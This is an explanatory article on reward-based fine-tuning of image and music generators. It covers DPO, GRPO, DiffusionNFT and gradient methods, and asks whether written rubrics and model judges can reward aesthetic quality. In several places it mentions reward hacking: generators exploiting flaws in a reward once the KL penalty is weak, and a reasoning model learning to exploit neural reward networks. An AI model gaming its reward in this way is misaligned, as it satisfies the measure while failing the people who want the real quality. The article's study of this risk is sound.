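# Reward-based fine-tuning of image, music and audio generators when quality is hard to put into rules

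## How a media generator is trained on a reward

Reward-based fine-tuning trains a generator (a model that produces images, music or other sound) to make outputs that earn a higher score on a chosen numerical measure, called the reward. It starts from the base model, which learned to imitate a large body of existing work during pretraining. Language models go through a similar stage, and several of the main algorithms come from language-model training. Fine-tuning is harder for images and sound because a good reward is harder to find, and because most current generators have no efficient way to compute the probability of a given output, which the standard algorithms require.

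Training a text-to-music model to be "more musical" requires a numerical score for each clip. *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a musician who wants a tense film cue that opens on sparse piano and grows into an orchestral climax. One clip might have the right mood but never develop, while another might develop well but sound cheerful. Scoring them means deciding which is better and by how much.

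They used a rubric, a written list of qualities with instructions for scoring each. An audio-language model, which takes in both sound and text, acts as the judge and marks every clip from 0 to 10 on seven qualities. The reward is a weighted mean of these marks. Match to the prompt has a weight of 0.25. Style and instrumentation, structure and ending, and production quality have weights of 0.15 each, and melody, rhythm and overall musicality have weights of 0.10 each. A clip with marks of 8, 6, 4, 9, 5, 7 and 6, in that order, gets 6.65. This score may not measure musicality, and how a training run can use it depends on how the generator makes its clips.

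### From tokens or noise to a finished output

Wang and colleagues trained two generators built on different principles. MusicGen-small is autoregressive: it produces a clip as a long string of tokens, each a code for a short slice of audio, and before every token it computes a probability for each code that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the codes that were in fact drawn gives the likelihood of the whole clip, or in logarithms

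$$\log p_\theta(x\mid c)=\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i},c),$$

where $x$ is the clip, $c$ the prompt and $\theta$ the model's weights. This likelihood is exact.

A diffusion model works on the whole output at once. During training, the network receives real examples with Gaussian noise mixed in and learns to undo the noise. To generate, one starts from pure noise and applies the network again and again until a clean image or clip remains. Flow matching is a close relative. It draws a straight line between a real example $x_0$ and a sample of noise $\epsilon$,

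$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\epsilon,$$

so that $t=0$ is the clean example and $t=1$ is pure noise. The direction of travel along this line, its velocity, is $\epsilon-x_0$. The network $v_\theta$ sees only the noisy mixture, the time $t$ and the prompt, and learns to predict the velocity by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(\epsilon-x_0)\big\|^2 .$$

Generation follows the line backwards, from noise at $t=1$ to a finished output at $t=0$, in a few dozen small steps. ACE-Step v1, the second music generator, works this way, as do the image generators Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. In practice, $x_0$ is usually a compressed code that a separate decoder expands into the image or sound.

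Nowhere in this procedure does a probability for the finished output appear. The model does define one, but only implicitly, through everything its velocities do to the initial noise. Recovering it means solving a costly differential equation or settling for a bound, as Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, point out. This matters because the textbook way of raising an expected reward $r$ is to make good outputs more probable:

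$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(x)]=\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big],$$

with $b$ a baseline such as the average reward. The formula never differentiates the reward, which may therefore be any black box. It does need $\log p_\theta(x)$.

*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two substitutes for the probability of an output. The first uses the probabilities of the individual denoising steps that led to the output. The second replaces $\log p_\theta(x)$ with minus the flow-matching loss on that output, which, for a suitable weighting of the noise levels, is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, up to a constant. Roughly, if the network predicts velocities well on noised copies of an output, that output is probable under the model. The algorithms below differ largely in which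 substitute they use, or how they avoid needing either.

### Embeddings, and the encoders behind many rewards

Many rewards are computed from embeddings rather than directly from pixels or waveforms. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network (an encoder) produces to represent an image, a sound or a text. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

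CLIP, from 2021, pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. Training moved each image's encoding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions, so the similarity between an image and a prompt gives a crude score for how well they match. CLAP does the same for audio and text, and the "CLAP score" of a music clip is the cosine similarity between the encodings of the clip and its caption. Because CLAP puts sound and text in the same space, *DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025) could steer a music generator using written descriptions of music as the reference examples, without any reference audio.

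DINO learns from images without captions. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses DINO's embedding of the whole image, which captures subject and general structure, and its embedding of each small patch, which captures texture and detail.

The encoder limits which differences the reward can detect. If two clips differ in how loose the drumming is but the encoder gives them the same embedding, a reward that relies on that encoder alone cannot favour either. An encoder trained on captions will probably capture what captions tend to mention.

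### The objective that the methods share

Raising the reward with no other constraint gives the generator every reason to abandon whatever the reward fails to measure. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[r(x,c)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}),\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}\right].$$

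Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model, frozen, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as the fine-tuned one puts its probability where the base model put little. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has a known solution, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, take as their starting point:

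$$p^*(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,c)/\beta\big).$$

The ideal fine-tuned model reweights the base model's outputs according to their reward. If the base model produces two clips equally often and their rewards differ by 0.2, the ideal model produces the better one $e^1\approx2.7$ times as often as the other when $\beta=0.2$, and $e^4\approx55$ times as often when $\beta=0.05$. An output that the base model never produces still has zero probability, whatever its reward.

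The constant $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it, because that would require summing over every possible output. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two outputs for the same prompt are compared. This is why practically every method here compares outputs within a prompt and ignores the absolute level of the reward.

### DPO: preferred and rejected pairs

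Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dates from 2023 and began with language models. It needs only pairs of outputs for the same prompt, a preferred one $x^+$ and a rejected one $x^-$. Solving the formula above for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(p^*/p_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(c)$, so the difference in reward within a pair equals a difference of log-ratios that the model itself supplies. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, a survey, give the resulting loss:

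$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^+\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^+\mid c)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(x^-\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^-\mid c)}\right]\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. At the start the fine-tuned model equals the base model, the square bracket is zero and every pair contributes $\log 2\approx0.69$. Training widens the gap in favour of the preferred output. A pair also loses influence as the model learns it: its weight in the gradient is 0.5 at the start and about 0.12 once $\beta$ times the gap has reached 2.

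The pairs can come from human judgments or from any reward. Wang and colleagues drew six clips per prompt from the base model, ranked them by rubric score and matched each of the top two with each of the bottom two, discarding ties and pairs whose scores were too close. Each judge rated about 26,000 clips. The pairs stayed fixed for the whole run. For the pairs that remain, DPO uses only which clip scored higher, so a small gap in scores counts the same as a large one.

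For MusicGen the log-ratios are exact. For ACE-Step they do not exist in usable form, and the group substituted differences in flow-matching loss, measured at a single noise level with the same noise for both clips:

$$\beta\big[(\ell_{\text{ref}}^{+}-\ell_\theta^{+})-(\ell_{\text{ref}}^{-}-\ell_\theta^{-})\big].$$

The expression is positive if the fine-tuned network reconstructs the preferred clip better than the base model does, and the rejected clip worse. The substitute fits the theory, but it is a noisy estimate. On ACE-Step, DPO hardly changed any of the automatic quality measures the group tracked. The group suspects the estimate is part of the reason, but could not separate its effect from that of training on pairs that never change.

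### GRPO: denoising as a sequence of decisions

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treated denoising as a sequence of decisions, which lets the probabilities of individual steps stand in for the likelihood. The state is the prompt, the time and the current noisy sample. The action is the next, slightly cleaner sample, and the reward arrives only at the end. *VGGRPO* (2026) explains that the likelihood of the full chain is intractable, but each step has an exact probability as long as it is drawn from a Gaussian.

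Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) came out of work on mathematical reasoning in language models in 2024. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, so that an output counts as good only when it beats the prediction. GRPO drops that network and samples several outputs for the same prompt instead. Each output's advantage is its distance from the group's mean, in units of the group's standard deviation:

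$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If four clips receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the deviations from it are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The squared deviations average 0.05, so the standard deviation is √0.05, or about 0.224. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. (Software that divides the sum of squares by three rather than four gives −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16.) Training makes the steps that led to the two higher-scoring clips more likely and those that led to the other two less likely.

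If all four clips receive 0.5, every deviation is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the advantages come out as zero. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score therefore wastes most of the computation.

Because of the division, rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 give exactly the same advantages as rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. This helps if the differences of 0.01 are real, but if they are noise in the judge, they influence training as strongly as true differences would.

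GRPO then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1T\sum_{t}\min\!\big(\rho_t^iA_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t^i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}},\qquad \rho_t^i=\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^i\mid x_t^i,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}^i\mid x_t^i,c)},$$

where $T$ is the number of denoising steps and $p_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that produced the samples. The ratio $\rho$ records how much more likely a step has become since then. Clipping it removes the incentive to push a step further once its probability has moved by more than a small fraction $\varepsilon$.

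In flow matching, the sampler is deterministic, so once the initial noise is fixed there are no decisions left to vary. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds fresh Gaussian noise at every step, with a correction that keeps the distribution of samples at each noise level unchanged. Each step is then a draw from a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, which makes $\rho$ easy to compute. In the paper's tests on rendering text inside images, too little noise slowed learning, a moderate amount worked best, and too much spoiled the images until every reward was zero and training failed. Using 10 denoising steps for training samples, compared with 40 for final images, was enough and made training more than four times as fast.

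With these changes, the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a benchmark in which an object detector checks counts, colours and positions. However, the method has to store the intermediate states of each sample during training, and it gives every step in a chain the same advantage whether or not that step helped. *DiffusionART* (2026) describes this poor credit assignment as the main limit on the method's efficiency.

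### DiffusionNFT: towards good samples, away from bad ones

Zheng and colleagues avoid likelihoods altogether. Their method, DiffusionNFT, keeps only the finished samples and their rewards, adds noise to those samples afresh, and trains on them with a modified version of the ordinary flow-matching loss. First it turns each reward into a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means average for the prompt. It then forms two predictions from the current network $v_\theta$ and an older copy $v_{\text{old}}$,

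$$v^+=(1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}}+\beta\,v_\theta,\qquad v^-=(1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}}-\beta\,v_\theta,$$

and minimises

$$w\,\|v^+-v\|^2+(1-w)\,\|v^--v\|^2,$$

where $v=\epsilon-x_0$ is the true velocity for that sample. (This $\beta$ sets the strength of the update and is not the KL coefficient.) The second prediction is a mirror image of the first: when $v_\theta$ moves one way from $v_{\text{old}}$, $v^-$ moves the other way.

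At the first update, $v_\theta$ and $v_{\text{old}}$ are still the same, so the update shifts the prediction in proportion to $(2w-1)(v-v_{\text{old}})$. A weight above 0.5 moves the network towards reproducing the sample, a weight below 0.5 moves it away, and a weight of 0.5 has no effect. Wang and colleagues' version of the formula gives the four clips in the example above weights of about 0.37, 0.46, 0.54 and 0.63, if the spread of rewards across the batch matches the spread within the group. Later in the run, once the two copies differ, a sample with an average reward pulls the network back towards the older copy.

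When Zheng and colleagues trained on the good samples alone, the model collapsed. With both good and bad samples, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO in their direct comparisons. Its GenEval score rose from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting score is low because Zheng and colleagues switched off classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference.

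The music experiments had similar results. With the same judge and rubric, DiffusionNFT improved ACE-Step two to three times as much as DPO did on caption match and predicted song aesthetics, and about thirty times as much on predicted audio quality. The two methods were tuned separately, so the ratios are approximate, but DiffusionNFT's advantage is hard to dispute. A run rated only about 4,000 clips. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) chose DiffusionNFT for FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4, two strong open image generators, in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*.

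DiffusionNFT's main weakness is instability. The older copy has to follow the current model at the right speed, and Zhu and colleagues warn that if it follows too closely, small drifts accumulate and the generator begins to exploit flaws in the reward. *DiffusionART* replaces the loss with one that doesn't need this tuning. On a 13-billion-parameter video generator, it matched the reward DiffusionNFT reached late in training with about a twelfth of the computing time, and it saved nearly as much compared with a fast version of Flow-GRPO.

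### Backpropagation: the reward's own gradient

DPO, GRPO and DiffusionNFT all treat the reward as a box that returns a number. When the reward is itself a neural network that reads an image or a sound, it can also return a gradient, which tells how the score would change with each small change in the output. Every denoising step is differentiable too, so the chain rule can carry that gradient back to the generator's weights:

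$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0,c)=\left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x_0}r(x_0,c).$$

A reward's gradient holds far more information than a single score, so training on gradients takes fewer samples. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduced the basic version of this method, DRaFT, which backpropagates through the entire sampling chain, and a variant that needs less compute because it backpropagates through only the last few steps.

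In *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain why the plain version fails at current model sizes. The computer has to keep the intermediate results of every step in memory. The gradient is also multiplied by a matrix at each step, so it can grow or shrink exponentially. If each of 40 steps stretched it by only 10%, it would grow by a factor of $1.1^{40}\approx45$. Earlier remedies shorten the gradient's path. ReFL (2023) differentiates a single late step and scores a one-step guess at the final image. DRTune (2024) picks a few steps and cuts the gradient between them. LeapAlign (2026) replaces the chain with two long jumps, but its gradient becomes unreliable when the jumps stray from the real path. FlowBP, the method Wang, Niu and colleagues propose, runs the sampler once without gradients, stores the states, and recomputes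 only a few chosen steps with gradients on, so memory grows with the number of steps recomputed. *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (2026) takes the reward's gradient only at the finished sample, then uses a regression loss to pass the information to the noisy states, with no backward pass through the sampler.

This approach requires a reward with a usable gradient. A program that counts giraffes has none, and in practice neither does a judge that writes its marks as text, so the approach won't work for the rubric in the music example.

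### The KL penalty in practice

DPO contains the penalty already, through the base model in its log-ratios. GRPO and DiffusionNFT usually add it as a separate term, and since the KL divergence between finished outputs is as intractable as their likelihood, they use a substitute:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2,$$

the squared difference between the velocities of the fine-tuned and the base model. In Flow-GRPO, where each step is Gaussian, this is the exact KL divergence of a step up to a known factor.

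Liu and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty. The GenEval score they trained on reached 0.95 either way. But on separate prompts, an automatic image-quality score called DeQA fell from the base model's 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, and only to 4.01 with it. When the reward was PickScore, a preference model (a network trained on human choices to predict which image people prefer), dropping the penalty didn't lower the quality scores, but variety collapsed, and different random seeds produced nearly the same picture. Training with the penalty took longer. Mao and colleagues argue that the penalty also limits how good the model can become.

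Passaro and colleagues raise a different objection. The velocity penalty constrains the route from noise to output, but the goal is to preserve the distribution of final outputs. With Gaussian steps and the right weighting, the penalty is an upper bound on the true divergence, so a small penalty guarantees a small change in the outputs. But a large penalty doesn't necessarily mean the outputs have changed much, because the model is penalized for taking a new route even when it arrives at the same images. Passaro and colleagues keep the velocity penalty for stability and add a second term that acts on the outputs themselves. At matched reward, this raised diversity by up to 29%.

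### Where the number can come from

Every method above assumes a reward already exists. In practice, the reward comes from one of five sources, and the source determines what a team must collect beforehand and whether it can backpropagate through the reward.

| Reward | What produces the number | What it needs | Usable gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | A measurement, such as an object count or a tempo in beats per minute | A property that software can measure reliably, and a target value in the prompt | Usually none |
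| Rubric | A judge that scores each output against written criteria | The criteria, a judge able to apply them, and at least one judge call per output; no human ratings | None if the judge writes its marks as text |
| Preference model | A network trained on human choices or ratings | Human judgements: 1,676 rated clips for Bai and colleagues, about 5 million votes for Ban and colleagues | Yes |
| Exemplar set | The distance between outputs and a collection of good examples, often the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of their embeddings | The examples and an encoder, plus a batch of outputs if the reward applies to sets; no human ratings | Often difficult or unstable |
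| Discriminator | A network trained to tell reference examples from generated ones | Reference images (eight per prompt for Mao and colleagues) and further training of the discriminator as the generator changes | Yes, in principle |

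## Why written criteria give a weaker signal for images and sound

Programs and rubrics are the cheapest rewards to set up because they need neither human ratings nor a collection of examples, but someone has to state what makes an output good. In 2025 Bai and colleagues argued that this is a problem for audio, music and video, which they called "highly perceptual". They wrote that reliable preference pairs are difficult and expensive to create for such media, and that criteria-based rewards, which had just become popular in language-model training, are difficult to adopt. They added that a reward learned from preferences can't easily serve a new goal without new preference data. They used a set of good examples as the target instead.

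The remark about criteria takes up half a sentence of the paper's introduction. It is a plausible motivation, but the paper doesn't test it, since none of its 20 rewards was a rubric. How far it holds depends on what "criteria-based" means, because language-model developers use at least three different procedures that fit the term.

### Programs, rubrics and constitutions

For criteria-based rewards, Bai and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1 (2025), a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason. Much of its reward came from programs that checked its answers. For maths problems, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place so that a program could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, its code had to pass a set of tests. The team avoided using neural networks to reward reasoning because they had found that, in large-scale training, the model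 learned to exploit the networks' flaws.

Many useful answers have no single correct form, but a developer can write a rubric for grading them. A rubric for a medical question might include items such as naming the likely cause and stating when to call an ambulance. A second model reads the answer and marks each item. If the items are narrow enough, marking them takes little more than reading comprehension.

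A constitution is looser still, because its principles are brief and leave nearly all the interpretation to the model that applies them. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a short list of general principles, such as a preference for the less harmful response. A model compares two responses against one principle from the list and picks the response that fits it better. Developers then train a preference model on these choices, which supplies the reward.

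Bai and colleagues' claim is easiest to defend for programs, because a program needs a definition exact enough to run and nobody has a formula for a convincing groove. The claim is less obvious for a rubric or a constitution, which needs only words that a model can apply. A written criterion can work as a reward for images or music if people can put the quality into words, the judge can perceive it, the score distinguishes between outputs for the same prompt, and the score still tracks quality once a generator is trained on it.

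### Can people put the quality into words?

The philosopher Frank Sibley, in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), gave the classic argument that written criteria can't settle aesthetic quality, at least not in the way a program would need. Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a painting uses pale blues and has kneeling figures in the foreground, but it takes taste to see that it is balanced, serene or lifeless. Sibley accepted that these aesthetic qualities depend on the plain features, so that a vase is delicate because of its colours and curves. But he held that no list of plain features, however long, guarantees that the vase is delicate, because something pale, slim and gently curved may be insipid instead.

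He compared this with calling someone intelligent. That word has no strict definition either, but enough evidence eventually establishes that it applies, and skill at chess never counts against it. In art, the same feature can count for or against a work, as when regular metre strengthens one poem but makes another monotonous.

A program that measures paleness and curvature is therefore a poor reward for delicacy. The argument doesn't apply to a rubric that uses the aesthetic word itself and has the judge mark how delicate the vase is. But such a rubric only names the quality, and the judge still has to recognise it.

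Sibley allowed that rules can exclude an aesthetic term. For example, a painting made up of a few pale bars can't be garish. In *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* (2009), Kulka goes further and argues that rules can also justify descriptive terms and negative verdicts. Pointed arches, ribbed vaults and flying buttresses are enough to conclude that a cathedral is Gothic. But he doesn't think rules can justify praise. He shows three well-balanced paintings, by Bellini, Jawlensky and Braque, that have nothing in common except their balance. He also imagines the *Mona Lisa* as a list of coloured points. Changing the eyes and mouth could ruin her expression while leaving more than 99% of the points the same. If he is right, written criteria should be better at catching defects and matching a style than at rewarding excellence.

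Beauty ratings can depend more on personal taste than on shared taste. People still agree about beauty far more than chance would allow, which is the usual argument that there is something for written criteria to capture. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* (Brielmann and Pelli, 2019), 757 people rated the beauty of photographs from a set of 900. The average ratings from men and from women correlated at 0.94, but individuals differed much more, with shared taste explaining 19% of the variance in ratings and personal taste 58%.

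Agreement between raters also varies with what they are rating. One measure is the correlation between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024) reports values of 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes and 0.31 for artworks, calculated from an earlier study's data. For pop singing, two earlier experiments gave 0.46 and 0.42.

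This doesn't refute Sibley, who set personal liking aside and wrote about the ability to notice things. Agreement in ratings shows that a number can capture something people share, but not that anyone can put it into words. It therefore supports learning a score from ratings more than it supports writing a rubric.

In the second of the two pop experiments reported in *Perceptual (but not acoustic) features predict singing voice preferences*, listeners also rated the voices on ten qualities such as breathiness, loudness and pitch accuracy. Bruder and colleagues found that these ratings predicted liking better than computed acoustic features such as the rate and extent of vibrato. But agreement about the qualities themselves was low. The paper cites research on spoken voices in which the reliability of untrained listeners' ratings was 0.85 for loudness and 0.31 for roughness. A rubric that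 included roughness would therefore rely on a word that people apply inconsistently.

### Can the judge perceive it?

A model may know what a chord progression is but fail to recognize one in a recording. *PianoBench* (Bradshaw, Bukey and colleagues, 2026) tests the two abilities separately with 250 multiple-choice questions about short piano passages, each provided as a recording and as a text transcript listing every note. The best score was 93.2% with transcripts and 80.4% with recordings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model with recordings, scored 89.2% with transcripts and 63.6% with no music, using only clues in the questions. No open-weight model exceeded 52.8% with recordings, and the recordings raised these models' scores by at most 6 points compared with no music.

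These factual questions about a single instrument should be easier than judging whether a full arrangement works. *PitchBench* (2026) also found that, across 28 tasks, five leading audio-language models were unreliable at recognizing pitch and had difficulty with several notes at once.

With photographs, much of the signal can be lost after the model has encoded the relevant information. *Lost in Read-out* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied five vision-language models that score photographs using a common method. The model completes a sentence about the image's quality, and the score is how much more strongly it favors "good" than "poor" as the next word. Across four datasets, these scores had rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.81 with average human ratings, where 1 means the same order.

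The group then looked inside the models. They used human ratings of 2,000 photographs to fit a probe, a simple linear formula that predicts the rating from a model's internal state. On other photographs from the same collection, the results were:

| What supplies the score | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder | 0.90–0.92 |
| Probe on the last layer of the language model | 0.84–0.91 |
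| The model's own answer | 0.54–0.80 |

Most of the information about quality that the probe used was already in the model, rather than learned from the 2,000 ratings. When the group fitted the same kind of probe to a randomly initialised copy of the smallest model's encoder, it reached 0.56, against 0.90 for the trained encoder. The largest drop came at the final step, where the model turned its internal state into a word.

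That step also introduced a bias. In all five models, the answer weighted colourfulness more and sharpness less than the last-layer probe did. In the main collection, colourfulness had no relation to human ratings (−0.02), while sharpness had the strongest relation of any image statistic examined (0.60). The group calls this part of the analysis exploratory, though the pattern recurred in a second dataset. Training a generator on such an answer would reward it for making images more vivid but give it little reward for making them sharper.

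Li, Cai and colleagues confirmed where the fault was by rewriting a single neuron in the last layer. In the smallest model, this raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.80, even with question wordings they had not used to fit the edit. But the edit had almost no effect when the model had to answer yes or no or give a mark from 1 to 5, and it helped with AI-generated images only after they refitted it on such images. Both limits matter for a reward, since a rubric judge typically gives marks and looks at generated images. The study is also about the technical quality of photographs, which is only part of what makes a picture good.

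Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, studied something closer to aesthetic judgement. They took 1,227 photographs from a Reddit forum where photographers ask for feedback, each with three critiques by forum members, and had nine multimodal models critique the same photographs. The forum members' critiques averaged 54 words, and only 48% mentioned composition, 23% lighting and about 11% mood. With the main prompt, which asked for 50 to 150 words, every model mentioned composition in at least 97% of its critiques, lighting in 62% to 93% and mood in 61% to 83%. The group counted mentions by keyword, which somewhat exaggerates the gap between people and models. Tighter word limits narrowed the gap but did not close it.

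The models also relied on the photographs less than one might expect. When the group gave them only the post's title and text, the embedding similarity between their critiques and the human ones fell by an average of 0.03. Supplying a wrong image lowered it by about 0.10. The strongest models depended more on the image, with a drop of 0.09 for Kimi-K2.6 when it was removed, so this weakness may shrink as models improve.

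When a model's critique of a picture mentions everything, it is harder to tell which point matters most in that picture than it is from a forum member's comments. A rubric with fixed weights has the same limitation. For example, Wang and colleagues' music rubric gives melody the same weight whether the prompt describes a pop song or a drone piece.

### Does the score separate outputs made for the same prompt?

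Fine-tuning compares several attempts by one generator at the same prompt, so a judge must be able to rank similar outputs, such as four versions of the same string quartet. A judge that can only tell a good quartet from a bad pop song is of no use for this.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?*, tested five open-weight audio-language models as judges on 2,748 clips from 31 music generators. Experts had rated each clip for musical quality and for how well it matched the prompt. They replaced each test clip with another generator's clip for the same prompt, then checked whether the judge's score followed the experts' rating of the replacement or of the original. For prompt match, all five judges' scores followed the rating of the replacement. For musical quality, only the scores from Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen3-Omni clearly did.

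Most of the five models did worse when they had to choose the better of two clips. Music Flamingo picked the second clip in 99% of pairs. Qwen3-Omni, the strongest of the five, stuck to one position in 25% of pairs and agreed with the experts in 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. The test did not include closed models, which may do better.

The task is hard for people too. A single expert's quality ratings correlated at 0.61 with the average of the other experts across all clips, but at only 0.25 among clips from the same generator, the kind that must be ranked during training.

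Programs run into a different difficulty with images. A program that counts objects may be accurate and still have nothing to distinguish, because an image either contains three giraffes or it doesn't. Suppose each image passes with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that a group of $G$ images all receive the same score, and so teach the generator nothing, is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

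With groups of eight, this is about 2.5% when $p=0.63$ and 85% when $p=0.98$. The criterion gives a weaker signal as the generator learns to satisfy it, even though the images that pass may still differ greatly in light and composition.

More detailed criteria can reveal some of the differences between generators that a coarser benchmark misses. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Qwen-Image-Bench* that older benchmarks give strong image generators nearly indistinguishable scores. Working with professional artists, they wrote 56 detailed criteria, including ones for aesthetics and creativity, and trained a judge on labels from 80 annotators from art academies. The judge's rankings correlate at 0.92 with those of experts. This is good evidence that visual quality can at least partly be put into criteria, though the judge also relied on expert labels for what the written criteria could not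 convey.

That benchmark ranks generators over 1,000 prompts, and averaging over many images removes a lot of noise. A judge can agree strongly with human raters about generators but only weakly about single outputs. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests, Audio Flamingo 3's quality scores correlated with the experts' at 0.73 across generators but at 0.24 across clips. Before using any such judge as a reward, a team would need to test it on several images made for the same prompt.

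### Does the score still track quality after training?

A score can match people's judgments on ordinary outputs because the things it measures usually occur together with quality. Training reinforces any output that raises the score, including outputs that have those things without the quality. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, the generator trained without a KL penalty got the objects right, but image quality dropped.

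Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how strongly each judge's quality score for music depended on experts' ratings of prompt match and musical quality. Qwen3-Omni's score depended mostly on prompt match (a coefficient of 0.37) and hardly at all on musical quality (0.07). They did not train a generator on this score, but a generator trained on it would probably learn to follow prompts more closely, raising its "quality" score with little improvement in the music.

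Sibley described a human version of this problem. A man without taste could use rules of thumb to judge whether objects are delicate and often be right, but a slight change in an object might make his judgment wrong. Reinforcement learning produces thousands of such changes and keeps those that score well. This is less of a risk in maths, where an answer that the checking program accepts is normally right.

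### Humour, prose and the limits of the claim

Language has the same problem, so pictures and sound can't be its only source. Sibley took his examples from poems and novels as readily as from paintings. A joke can have a short set-up, a surprise and good timing and still not be funny, and a paragraph can follow every rule in a style guide and still be dull. DeepSeek's kind of reward doesn't help here, so a developer who wants funnier jokes has to rely on human preferences or a model's ratings, as does one who wants better grooves.

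Model judges can disagree widely even about text, such as the photo critiques. Ghiasvand and colleagues gave four language-model judges the same pairs of critiques, one by a model and one by a person, and asked which was more useful. For critiques by InternVL3-8B, a small model, GPT-4o preferred the model's version in 81% of pairs and Claude Opus 5 in 9%. The judges largely agreed on how similar the two critiques were in content, but differed over what makes a critique useful, which the instructions did not define. All four preferred the critiques of the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, to the human ones in most pairs.

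Images and music have some properties that are easy to state and check, such as the number of objects, the spelling on a sign, the tempo or the length of a clip. Whether a case is easy or hard depends on whether the desired quality has a reliable test, and both kinds of case occur in every medium.

Language still has two advantages over images and sound. First, a model judging text receives the same words a reader would, while a model judging music depends on an encoder that may lose what matters. Most of the models that *PianoBench* tested with the same music both through an encoder and as text did better with the text. Second, much of what people want from a language model, such as correct answers and working code, can be tested. Much less of a song or picture can be tested, and a generator can pass every test and still produce something nobody wants to hear or look at.

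## Writing a rubric and checking that a model can apply it

Building a rubric reward takes six steps: choosing the dimensions, describing the evidence for each, anchoring the scale, setting the weights, screening the judge, and training. Wang and colleagues published the full wording of their seven-dimension music rubric, tested it with three judges and two generators, and found that the results depended heavily on the judge.

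### From dimensions to a single number

The score on each dimension should be able to change without changing the others. Wang and colleagues gave the judge the example of a polished clip in the wrong genre, which should score low on prompt alignment and high on production. Six of their seven dimensions are fairly specific. The seventh, overall musicality, covers artistic appeal that the other six miss.

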